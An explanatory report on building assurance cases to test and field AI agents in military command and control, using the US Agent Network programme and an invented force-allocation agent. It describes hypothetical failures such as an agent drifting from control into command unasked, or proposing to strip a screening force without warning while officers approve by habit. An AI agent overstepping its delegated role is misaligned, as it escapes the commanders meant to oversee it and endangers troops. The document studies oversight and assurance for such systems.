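# Assurance cases for AI agents in military command and control

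## AI agents in military command, and why fielding them needs an argued case

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that support it. Staffs do most of the daily work. They track where friendly and enemy forces are, write plans, coordinate with other headquarters and work out which unit should do what next. Armed forces are starting to give parts of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is a model with memory, tools and a control loop that pursues a goal over many steps without anyone dictating each one.

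Before a commander relies on such an agent, someone has to judge it acceptable for the job and be able to explain why. An assurance case structures that explanation as claims about the system, evidence relevant to those claims, and an argument that connects the two.

### Command, control and where an agent fits

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) starts from the US military's definition of command and control (C2) because it separates two functions: command, which sets the intent and the initial conditions, and control, which changes those conditions as events unfold. For example, a general who orders a division to seize a river crossing by dawn and names the lead brigade is commanding, while a staff officer who reroutes a fuel convoy because a bridge is down is controlling.

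The definition does not specify who performs each function, so an analyst can describe what has moved from a person to a machine before settling whether doctrine allows the move. Rerouting the convoy is control. If the agent also concludes from the fallen bridge that the crossing matters less than it did yesterday, and reorders everyone's tasks accordingly, it is moving towards command, possibly without anyone having decided that it should.

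Richard and colleagues also use a second framework, from the command theorists Alberts and Hayes, which describes any way of organising C2 by who decides what, who exchanges information with whom, and who knows what. Agents change all three at once. Even a seemingly clerical choice, such as which sensor to query next, determines what information the commander will have to reason with, so an agent that makes this choice holds a small decision right that used to belong to a person.

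C2 is also demanding for any software because information is incomplete, adversaries try to corrupt it, and mistakes have consequences in real time. The system's output then passes through human operators, who may trust it too much or too little.

Richard and colleagues, based at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, drew 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and held about a dozen interviews. They did not run any agents themselves, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the problems they identify.

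### The parts of an agent

Suppose a planning officer wants options for resupplying a brigade. The officer enters the objective through the operator interface, which people use to delegate a goal, watch progress, receive recommendations and override them. The orchestrator, which is the control loop, then breaks the objective into tasks, calls the model, checks the output and calls the model again.

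The model is a general-purpose AI model of the kind that also powers chatbots. It interprets the request, reasons about it and selects the next action. That action is often a call to a tool, a function the agent can invoke, such as a query to a logistics database or a message to another C2 system. The result goes into memory, which the model uses in its next step of reasoning. Memory includes the working context of the current session, whatever the agent retains between sessions and shifts, and the stored documents it can search. For a larger job, the orchestrator may also create subagents, further instances that each work on part of the task, such as road capacity or fuel consumption, and send back a result.

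A fielded system may arrange these parts differently, but the model will still be only one of them. Testing the model alone therefore leaves out the memory, the tools and the loop. Even a test of the whole agent leaves out the operators and other agents that will surround it in a headquarters.

Richard and colleagues describe five scenarios for such agents:

- In common operating picture maintenance, an agent keeps a shared picture of the situation for a maritime task group, chooses which radar, aircraft or sonar feed to query next, and carries the picture over from one watch to the next.
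- In adaptive operational planning, an agent turns a campaign objective into courses of action over a long planning cycle, with subagents for supply, strike and intelligence collection.
- In multi-echelon coordination, an agent turns strategic direction into guidance for lower headquarters, flags tactical developments that need a higher commander's attention, and adjusts priorities in between.
- In coalition operations, an orchestrating system combines the output of several nations' agents, each working under its own rules of engagement and classification rules.
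- In force allocation, an agent tracks the readiness and availability of units across a theatre and proposes new tasks for them without waiting for a request.

They also list seven properties that make agents like these hard to test. The examples below are hypothetical, and most adapt one of the scenarios.

| Property | Meaning | Illustration in C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | The agent keeps context across sessions and operators, so its state in service differs from its state when tested | An officer coming on watch inherits a picture that the agent built up over the past week |
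| Objective flexibility | The agent's priorities change with circumstances, without explicit instruction | After the enemy repositions, a planning agent turns from supply to strike options before anyone asks |
| Expanding integration | The set of connected platforms, databases and tools grows after certification | New units join the force, and an allocation agent begins to draw on their reporting systems |
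| Open-ended action space | Actions arise from reasoning towards a goal, so designers cannot list them all beforehand | Given the goal of keeping a reserve, an agent proposes splitting a battalion in a way no planner foresaw |
| Proactive information seeking | The agent selects its own sources | An agent queries airborne radar and leaves an allied report unread, and the picture reflects that choice |
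| Accumulated non-determinism | Small variations at each step feed the next, so identical starts can end far apart | Two runs on the same morning's unit reports yield different allocation plans |
| Multi-agent coordination and delegation | Agents pass work to one another, often in ordinary language | A supply subagent's summary omits a caveat about fuel, and the orchestrator plans on the summary |

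Most of these properties are also reasons for wanting an agent in the first place. A planning aid that forgot everything at the end of each shift and consulted only a fixed list of sources would be far easier to test, but much less helpful to a staff. Keeping these properties, however, weakens several assumptions on which established test methods rest.

### Agent Network

The most prominent public programme of this kind is American. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects". The second, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Under the strategy, each project had six months to deliver a first demonstration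 to users.

The launch came on 25 June, two weeks before that deadline. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Palantir, a data-integration firm, and Lumbra, which makes software for orchestrating agents, supply the foundations. MeriTalk, a trade news outlet, reported that the agents would first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting.

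Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) says the aim is to embed the agents in existing C2 systems such as Maven Smart System. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts, and Palantir is its main contractor. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Its use is also spreading beyond intelligence work. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reported in September that the department was extending Maven to force disposition, and that the department's digital chief saw further uses in logistics and readiness data. An agent would need those data to recommend which unit should go where. Such an agent is easy to imagine, but these reports don't establish that one is already in service.

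The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Taken at face value, this means that a person approves every strike. The statements cover much less of what happens before the approval. The agents search the systems and turn findings into options, and a commander with only seconds to decide will mostly choose among the options on the screen. The commander can therefore make every formal decision and still depend on software for the options.

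The department also promised that Agent Network will be subject to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

No test results for Agent Network have surfaced since. The Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, an overview from a company that runs defence-industry events, repeats the promise. It also quotes a Pentagon official who praised the test and evaluation team for working "tirelessly" on how to evaluate AI workflows, but he was speaking in April, before the launch. Wheatley (2026), in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI*, reported in November that investors had put new money into one of the contractors, which is evidence of commercial confidence but little else. The department may well hold unreleased results, because programmes that touch targeting seldom publish their failure rates.

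The January strategy, however, gives reasons not to take the promise on trust. It told the department to "eliminate blockers" to a list of things that includes test and evaluation. That could mean removing whatever slows testing, or it could mean that testing is itself a blocker. The end of the sentence refers to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. The strategy also created a board with power to waive any requirement that is not in statute, and it declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It called for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, so an agent could be running on a different model a few months after testers examined it.

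The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the Pentagon's course, argues that the department has sharply curtailed its testing and evaluation of major weapons systems. Even with full staffing, testers would face a technical problem, because the methods and tools for assessing AI-enabled systems are still emerging, as the Pentagon's own Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network programme called it a major challenge to track how every agent is performing. The official was talking about the many agents that offices across the department are building for themselves, so the remark applies only indirectly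 to Agent Network.

This leaves outsiders with nothing to check the department's promise against, though it doesn't show that the department has broken it. Insiders could be in the same position if nobody has written down what the tests were supposed to establish.

### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

The promise combines activities that are better kept separate. Richard and colleagues define testing as generating data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. The fielding authority, the person or office that decides whether the system may be used and accepts the remaining risk, weighs that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule. This authority usually sits outside the test organisation because testers should not weigh their own findings against a deadline.

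If the roles are kept separate, testers can do excellent work and report that an agent performs badly, and a fielding authority can accept that report and still field the agent because the alternative is an exhausted staff that performs worse. That decision may be defensible, but it would not be defensible to claim afterwards that the agent passed its tests.

US Army Cyber Command separates collecting data on its AI agents from deciding how much autonomy to give them, though its agents do cyber work rather than the staff work of C2. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that soldiers watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether an agent may continue a task unsupervised. The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all the work still had a human in the loop. MeriTalk's *Army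 Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* adds that humans check the agents' output daily and that the command plans to widen the agents' autonomy gradually as they demonstrate what they can do. The board's decision has to rest on some standard for how much an agent must demonstrate, and an outsider would most like to see that standard.

The promise about Agent Network has the same gap, because it names activities and no results. A programme could keep that promise by running thousands of tests, filing every report and convening an oversight board each month, while nobody learned whether the agents could be relied on in a real headquarters. Richard and colleagues worry that results like these can satisfy the process without justifying the step from behaviour in the test to behaviour in the field. The department, or any ministry that makes a similar commitment, should therefore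 be asked what would show that it has kept its promise. Instead of just listing completed tests, the answer has to state what must be true of the agent and explain why the tests are a reason to believe it.

### An invented agent

The agent and figures in the following example are invented, and the example resembles the force allocation scenario above.

The agent tracks the status of every unit in a theatre of operations. It reads readiness reports, queries logistics feeds and communications networks when it finds gaps, and retains information from previous days. When a unit finishes a task, takes losses or becomes free, the agent looks for a better use of the force and proposes a reassignment. It makes about 200 such proposals a day. A staff officer approves or rejects each one, and no unit moves without that approval.

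Most of the agent's proposals are routine, and many mistakes would do little harm. If it sends an engineer company to the second-best of two bridges, the result is a lost afternoon. The failure of concern involves the main effort, the force whose success the operation chiefly depends on. Another unit is screening that force, watching for the enemy from a position to its front or flank so that it can give warning. Shortly before the commander commits the main effort, the agent proposes moving the screening unit to another task and attaches no warning to the proposal.

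This can happen without the agent malfunctioning in any ordinary sense. A screening unit on a quiet flank has little to report, so in the status data it can look much like an idle one. The order committing the main effort may be in a planning system that the agent did not query that morning. The reassignment is reasonable given the information the agent gathered. The officer sees a proposal in the same format as the other 200 and has no particular reason to question this one.

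If the officer approves the agent's proposal, the main effort will advance with nobody watching its flank, and the decision will be recorded as a human's. An agent with this flaw could also score very well in testing, because nearly everything it proposes is sound.

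## How an assurance case is put together

Because a high average score could hide the invented agent's flaw, its assurance case has to deal with screening units directly.

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposed "dependability cases" for autonomous military systems, with the same three elements of claim, evidence and argument. The paper came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that serves the US defence department. It uses "dependability" to cover safety, reliability, cybersecurity and mission performance, so a dependability case is in effect an assurance case with a broad top claim.

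### Claims, evidence and argument

Richard and colleagues adopt the three elements and describe what happens when one is missing. Without evidence for the claims, there is no basis for confidence. For example, a supplier might promise that the agent "understands the commander's intent" and provide nothing to support it.

Evidence without claims comes from unfocused testing. Testers might run the example agent on a year of old readiness reports, ask officers how many of its proposals they would approve, and record the percentage. The figure would probably be high, but it would not help assess how the agent handles screening units, because nobody had decided beforehand that they mattered.

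The lack of a sound argument is harder to spot than a missing claim or test report, because a file with claims and evidence looks complete. Suppose the claim is that the agent does not strip the main effort of its screening force, and the evidence is a week-long exercise in which it never did. In the exercise, the agent started with an empty memory, and every order was in a system that it queried. In theatre, it has been running for a month, and the decisive order may arrive outside that system. Whether the exercise supports the claim depends on those differences, and nobody has examined them.

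Tate and colleagues compare deciding to field an autonomous system with issuing a driving licence. A licence lets the holder drive certain vehicles on public roads, and buses need a separate one. A licence reflects enough assurance for its purpose, which is less than proof beyond all doubt. Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance routes and has trouble with high winds and tall obstacles. An authority might first license it for light winds over flat terrain, then for either stronger winds or obstacles but not both, and only later for general use.

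They also accept many kinds of evidence, including how developers built the system, what testers can demonstrate about it by mathematical proof or experiment, its service history in similar settings, and earlier certification of related claims. For an AI agent, a well-kept development record is fairly weak evidence, because much of the agent's behaviour comes from a model that another company trained.

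### From Toulmin to the safety case

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out the best-known form of the idea that evidence needs an argument to connect it to a claim. In his standard example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject and offers as data that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant connecting the two is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Statutes provide backing for the warrant, the word "presumably" qualifies the claim, and a rebuttal lists the exceptions, such as Harry's parents both being foreigners. An assurance case keeps most of this structure, with evidence in place of Toulmin's data and an argument in place of his warrant.

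Hazardous industries use safety cases, which are assurance cases whose top claim is about safety. Under a prescriptive regime, an operator follows a set process and the regulator assumes that the process produces safety. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to argue that its particular installation is safe enough, and the regulator can reject the argument. Britain moved its offshore oil industry to safety cases after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

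Software later moved toward assurance cases too. Tate and colleagues recount that engineers in aviation, medicine and civil engineering came to doubt that process rules alone were enough for increasingly complex systems. In 2007 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended certifying the dependability of critical systems on the basis of evidence.

### Two ways of writing a case down

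A long case in ordinary prose is hard to check, so engineers usually draw it. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, partly because they found Toulmin's scheme awkward for safety arguments. It has six main elements:

- A goal is a claim that the case has to support.
- A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals.
- A solution points to a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
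- Context fixes the setting, or the meaning of a term, for the goal beside it.
- An assumption is a statement that the author takes as true without supporting it.
- A justification gives the reason for a choice, usually the choice of strategy.

The main alternative is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a CAE claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, and the argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim.

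The notations overlap heavily, and most cases could be translated from one to the other. They differ in where the reasoning goes. An author using GSN can attach a test report directly to a goal without explaining why the report supports it. CAE gives that explanation its own node. This is a real advantage for AI agents, because the inference from test results to performance in the field is the weak part of the case, and an empty node at least prompts somebody to fill it. A GSN author can get much the same effect by writing the justifications out in full.

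### A fragment for the example agent

Here is a small piece of a case for the invented agent, in GSN terms:

- Goal 1: The agent never proposes moving a unit that is screening the main effort without attaching a warning.
  - Context 1: A theatre headquarters in which a staff officer approves or rejects every proposal, and in which the agent runs in one recorded configuration of model, memory and tools.
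  - Strategy 1: Argue separately that the agent finds out what the unit is doing and that it acts on what it finds.
    - Goal 2: Whenever the agent makes a proposal, it has just read the unit's current orders.
      - Assumption 1: The planning system holds every order in force.
      - Solution 1: Logs of the agent's queries to the planning system during simulated operations.
    - Goal 3: If the orders show that the unit is screening the main effort, the agent attaches a warning.

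If Goals 2 and 3 and the assumption all hold, Goal 1 follows, because a proposal without a warning could only come from an agent that did not know about the screening task or one that knew and stayed silent. A justification beside the strategy could record that reasoning. The uncertainty now lies in lower-level statements that are narrow enough to test.

Goal 3 in the fragment has no support beneath it. GSN marks such goals with a small diamond so that reviewers can find them quickly. The word "never" is also a problem, because no finite set of tests can establish that something never happens. A real case would need to state an acceptable rate.

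An agent that proposed nothing would satisfy Goal 1. Tate and colleagues note that any dependability claim divides into safety claims, about what will not happen, and liveness claims, about what must eventually happen. Goal 1 is a safety claim, so the case needs another branch to show that the agent finds moves worth making. The two branches are in tension. An agent that attached a warning to all 200 proposals would also satisfy Goal 1, but the officers would stop reading the warnings within a week.

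Teams do better to build such a case before they build the tests. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, works backwards from the properties a case should have to the arguments it needs, then to the evidence, the measurements and the instruments that take them. For Solution 1, the measurement is which orders the agent read and when, so the agent has to log every query with the time and the version of the order. This logging has to be set up before the exercise, because the data can't be collected afterwards.

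### Defeaters

Anyone with staff experience will have objections to that fragment. The useful ones are defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might be wrong. "AI is unpredictable" is not a defeater because it doesn't identify anything to check.

Engineers borrowed the term "defeater" from epistemology, where John Pollock separated reasons to think a conclusion false from reasons to think that the evidence fails to support it. For example, a recorded run in which the agent moved a screening unit without warning would count directly against Goal 1. Finding that the logs came from an earlier version of the model would undermine Solution 1. Even if the logs are sound, a third defeater could challenge the inference from them. The planning system always answered in the simulation, but it may time out in the field, and the agent may then fall back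 on what it remembers.

A case records each defeater next to the node it attacks, with its current status and the name of whoever raised it. The team can answer the defeater with new evidence, change the agent, narrow the claim, or leave the defeater open. The fielding authority should see any open defeaters before accepting the remaining risk.

Suppose the team tests the objection about memory by running longer simulations with an unreliable network, and finds that the agent does sometimes rely on yesterday's orders. The team then changes the control loop to block any proposal without a recent query behind it. This answers the defeater but creates another, because a long outage would now block all the agent's proposals exactly when a staff is busiest. The team might accept this and add to the context that officers must be ready to allocate forces by hand. The final case is longer and less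 flattering than the first draft, but it gives the fielding authority much more information. A team that deleted each defeater after answering it would lose most of that value, since the next change to the agent may revive an old objection.

*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) holds that a justification is compelling only if its argument is indefeasible, in the philosophical sense that no further information would overturn it. A C2 case can hardly meet that standard literally, because an adversary is working to create situations that nobody considered. It can show that capable people looked for defeaters, meaning information that would overturn the argument, and what they did about each one they found. There is no settled way to measure how much confidence a reader should then have.

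### Three layers

Goal 1 concerns the agent, but the commander cares about the flank. Richard and colleagues distinguish three nested levels: the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system, which adds other agents, the operators and their organisation. A C2 case needs claims at each level. For the invented agent they might look like this:

| Layer | Claim | What it can take from the layer below | What it has to show for itself |
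|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Given a unit's orders, the model recognises a screening task | Nothing, as this is the bottom layer | Recognition across the formats and abbreviations that real headquarters use |
| Agent | The agent never proposes moving a screening unit without a warning | The model recognises the task when the orders are in front of it | The agent fetches the right orders, and old memory does not crowd them out |
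| Deployed system | The headquarters does not unscreen the main effort by mistake | A warning accompanies any such proposal | Officers notice the warning, understand it and have time to act on it |

A result from a lower layer can be used in a higher one only if it still applies there. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires a team that demonstrates performance outside the final operational system to analyse, understand and mitigate the differences between the test setting and that system. For the example agent, a model that spots a screening task in a one-page order may miss it after 40 pages of status reports, so the agent's case can't simply cite the model's score on one-page orders.

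A component's weaknesses carry over to the larger system more readily than its strengths. If the model confuses a screening task with a rest period, the agent will too, unless something in the control loop catches the error. Richard and colleagues note more generally that the software around a model may constrain its limitations but doesn't remove them. JSP 936 similarly requires teams to pass any new hazard that AI introduces up to the system-level safety process.

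The bottom layer is weak in any case. Richard and colleagues regard evaluating frontier models as an open problem for the companies that make them, and cite failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026. A military programme may not control the layer either. Lee and colleagues note that AI applications often depend on models from outside suppliers, who can update them without the system owner's consent. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models would have a similar effect by choice, since each new model would call into question any part of the agent's assurance case that relied on the old one.

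### What defence bodies ask for

Britain has the firmer tradition of using safety cases in defence. Defence Standard 00-056 sets safety management requirements for defence systems and binds suppliers whose contracts invoke it. Its 2007 issue called for a safety case for a specific application in a specific environment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), part of its general safety management system, also includes safety cases for equipment.

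JSP 936 brings AI into this arrangement. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Teams must analyse AI-specific safety risks and include them in the relevant wider safety cases. Where appropriate, they must demonstrate compliance with 00-056. If a supplier builds on third-party software, as nearly every developer of AI agents does, the team must require compelling arguments that this hasn't undermined confidence in the result. More broadly, the directive recommends, but does not require, that teams support their claims about the sufficiency of their testing with evidence.

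So the compulsory part ties AI to the safety case of a larger system, which doesn't suit a force allocation agent well. If the agent reassigns the units screening an advancing force, soldiers may die, but this isn't an accident in the sense that a brake failure is. A programme could therefore conclude that its staff tool is not safety-related. Under JSP 936, teams should still seek a level of confidence that matches the mission risk as well as the safety risk, but a programme that has decided it doesn't need a safety case might meet that expectation with something much less rigorous.

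The ministry requires an assurance case, but people may not yet know how to write a good one. The directive's cover note describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warned in a notice that AI may introduce safety risks that are difficult to quantify in the overarching system safety case.

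The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026), a guide to developmental testing, recommends assurance case arguments as a best practice. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) build a whole process around assurance cases in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They come from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, but their framework is a proposal, not policy.

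The top-level claim is that a system that stays within its defined scope will do its job without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers first define the subordinate claims and agree how stakeholders will review and accept the case. They then test and fix the system until the stakeholders accept the case. After fielding the system, they monitor it and reassess it at intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

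The best argument for the framework is that it can catch risks that fall between specialists. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a security team that checks a robot's software for familiar vulnerabilities while a safety board checks its mechanical reliability. Both are satisfied, but neither has checked whether doctored sensor data could make the robot manoeuvre dangerously. Under a single top claim, somebody is responsible for checking that. Kapusta and colleagues also expect a shared case to speed up fielding, because developers would no longer rerun tests and rewrite reports for each office. That expectation is in tension with a strategy that lists testing among the areas to clear of "blockers".

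However, the framework lets developers and their organisations decide what levels of performance and risk are acceptable and choose most of the methods. A programme could follow every step and still make undemanding claims. Kapusta and colleagues concede that practical use needs more detail. Their office also leads Agent Network, so it would be fair to ask the department whether Agent Network has such an assurance case and who accepted it.

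### Safety cases for frontier models

The companies that build the underlying models have recently adopted assurance cases too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as nascent, and much of the work so far consists of templates and classifications.

Lee and colleagues offer the fullest vocabulary for the parts of an assurance case. They sort claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based types, and arguments into demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative ones. They sort evidence into seven types, which are empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, model-based and operational. The categories may overlap, and they are best used as a checklist. For instance, a team whose evidence is all empirical might ask why it has no operational evidence from the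 field.

Comparative arguments matter most for C2. Lee and colleagues explain that there is often no stable right answer to test an AI system against, so developers argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. JSP 936 also allows this argument. For example, if AI takes over route planning from people, its risk of failure should be no greater than theirs. The argument is attractive for force allocation because there is seldom one correct place for a battalion. But it requires knowing how often human staffs leave a main effort unscreened by mistake, and few headquarters are likely to have recorded this.

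OpenAI has moved from safety case templates towards practice. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star", acknowledging that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

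Defence programmes could copy the review part of this almost unchanged. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜 in the Chinese financial press, says that someone from another team writes a dissent report on flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can then veto the training run. The dissent report makes someone outside the training team responsible for finding defeaters. People who have spent a year on an agent are badly placed to find the flaw in their own argument, and a military team with a demonstration due in six months has even less reason to look for it.

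The subject matter transfers less well. A developer's safety case mostly concerns harm that a model must not cause, while a C2 case must also show that the agent does useful work. OpenAI's guidelines are narrower still. They cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A ministry that bought such a model could cite the training case, if OpenAI shared it, as evidence about how the developer built the bottom layer. The ministry would still have to argue that the allocation agent reads the right orders and that an officer notices its warning.

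## What a claim must state before anyone can accept or reject it

Two officers could watch the same exercise and disagree about whether "the agent is safe for force allocation", because the claim doesn't define a failure or specify how many failures would be too many. Suppose the agent proposes moving a screening unit and a staff officer rejects the proposal. One observer could conclude that the review process worked as intended, and the other that the agent failed at its most important task.

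A testable claim about the invented agent that proposes moving units between tasks might read as follows, with figures that are also invented.

> In the named theatre and staff cell, with the listed tools and data feeds, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's proposals would remove the main effort's screening force without a warning. Test evidence supports this rate at 95% confidence. A staff officer approves or rejects every proposal. The claim is valid for 30 days or until a listed change. The theatre commander decides whether to accept it.

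At 200 proposals a day, the agent makes 6,000 in 30 days. If it only just met the claim, about six of those would be of this kind. The commander has to judge whether six is tolerable, and the first wording gave no basis for that judgment.

### The parts of the claim

| Part | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Proposing reassignments to a staff officer | Testers don't know which tasks to set |
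| Setting | One theatre and one staff cell | Nobody can check whether an exercise resembled the place of use |
| Tools and data | The listed feeds, including the planning system | An agent that has lost the planning system would still fall under the claim |
| Failure | A proposal that strips the main effort of its screen, with no warning | Testers have nothing to count |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 proposals | A single failure might refute the claim or leave it intact, depending on the reader |
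| Confidence level | 95% | A clean run of 50 proposals would support the claim as well as a clean run of 50,000 |
| Human role | An officer approves or rejects every proposal | Testers don't know whether to measure the agent alone or the agent and officer together |
| Accepting authority | The theatre commander | Nobody has to say whether the test result is good enough |
| Expiry | 30 days or a listed change | Nobody can tell which month's agent the results describe |

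Defining the failure takes the most care. Richard and colleagues compare a proposal to move a maintenance unit between support areas with one to move the screening unit an hour before the commander commits the main effort. Testers commonly sort cases into classes and sample from each, assuming that cases in the same class will turn out alike. Both proposals are unit reassignments, so a tester could put them in the same class, sample the maintenance move and never test the screening move.

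Naming the failure distinguishes the dangerous proposal from others, but the wording can still leave gaps. If two units screen the main effort, the agent could propose moving one, then propose moving the other before the officer has dealt with the first proposal. Either move alone would leave a screen in place, but both together would remove it. The team also has to define "warning" carefully enough to exclude a line at the bottom of a long justification.

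The choice of denominator also matters. Suppose 1 in 100 proposals involves a screening unit, or 60 in 30 days. An agent that mishandled six of them would get screening wrong one time in ten and still be exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 proposals. A rate per proposal converts easily into the expected number of failures, which the commander needs. A rate per proposal involving a screening unit better measures whether the agent recognises screening tasks. A team could reasonably state both rates.

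A test at the 95% level would wrongly support the claim at most 5% of the time if the agent's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the agent is good enough. Six failures is the average for an agent at the limit, not a cap. Even if failures occurred independently, about one 30-day period in twelve would have ten or more failures.

In this claim, testers count the agent's proposals before an officer sees them. The officer's approval is a condition of use, and its value as a safeguard needs separate evidence. That condition may also change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The doctrine covers targeting, but a headquarters could make a similar change to force allocation and let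 moves go ahead unless somebody objected. Six bad proposals could then become orders with no change in the agent's measured rate.

The team needs to list in advance the changes that would make the claim expire. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, offers a starting point. It requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those in the original review. Most of that list would suit an allocation agent, and a team could add a new data feed or a change to the officers' role. The list would still miss changes that nobody declares, such as three weeks of accumulated memory, so the claim also needs an expiry date.

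Somebody also has to notice when a listed change happens. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

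### Mission envelopes

The claim applies only within the mission envelope, which consists of the agent's role, setting, tools and data, and any limits on them.

The model comes from automated driving, where an operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain road types, speeds, weather and times of day. Developers need one because nobody can test a car on every road in every condition. They pair it with a list of competencies that the car must show there, such as giving way to a pedestrian. They then draw test scenarios from the domain and report how much of it the tests covered.

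Richard and colleagues suggest adapting this approach to C2. Testers can't list everything an agent might do, so they can't measure how much of it they have tested. A declared operational space would give them something to measure coverage against. For the allocation agent, the declaration might set the largest number of units, the kinds of operation, the maximum age of a readiness report and the longest network outage. The competencies might include recognising a screening task in an order and noticing that a report is out of date. The testers could then tell the commander which parts of the declared space they had covered, for example every kind of operation but no outage longer than an hour.

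Richard and colleagues acknowledge two obstacles. A developer can state road types and weather fairly completely in advance, but a military operation is contested and hard to describe that way. C2 also has an adversary, who could learn which conditions make the agent work badly and push the headquarters into them.

A limit is useful only if somebody in the headquarters can observe it. "No readiness report older than six hours" meets this requirement because the system can check the time on each report. If the envelope excluded "enemy deception", the officers would have no way of knowing that they had left the envelope, and the team could blame almost any failure on deception afterwards.

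The envelope should also specify what happens at its limits. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break it off or ask the operator for further input. An allocation agent could similarly stop proposing moves and tell the officer why.

A team under pressure will be tempted to narrow the envelope until the agent passes. A claim about ten units in calm conditions with perfect communications might be well supported, but the operation could leave that envelope soon after it begins. The commander should therefore ask how much of the expected operation falls inside the envelope, as well as how the agent performs there.

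### Ten claims that still need numbers

The example claim concerns one failure of one agent. Richard and colleagues derive ten more general claims from the assumptions behind established test methods. For each assumption, they ask what a tester would need to characterise for it to hold. The first three claims concern whether anyone can specify the system's behaviour in advance, the next three whether it stays stable, and the last four whether evidence about single agents still applies when they work together. The right-hand column, added here, gives examples of what a fielding authority would still have to decide.

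| Claim | What it states | What the authority must still set |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission envelope | The agent is trusted for a delimited C2 role and context | How far conditions may stray before use stops |
| Trajectory-grounded correctness | Evaluators can recognise unsafe or invalid plans even when the final answer looks acceptable | The share of bad plans that evaluators may miss |
| Executable constraints | High-consequence actions undergo a check against formal or semi-formal rules before commitment | Which actions count as high-consequence |
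| Discrimination | Testers can separate a change in behaviour from the system's ordinary noise and characterise it | The smallest change that must raise an alarm |
| Diagnosis | Testers can trace a change to its source and judge it as warranted reprioritisation or drift | How many changes may stay unexplained |
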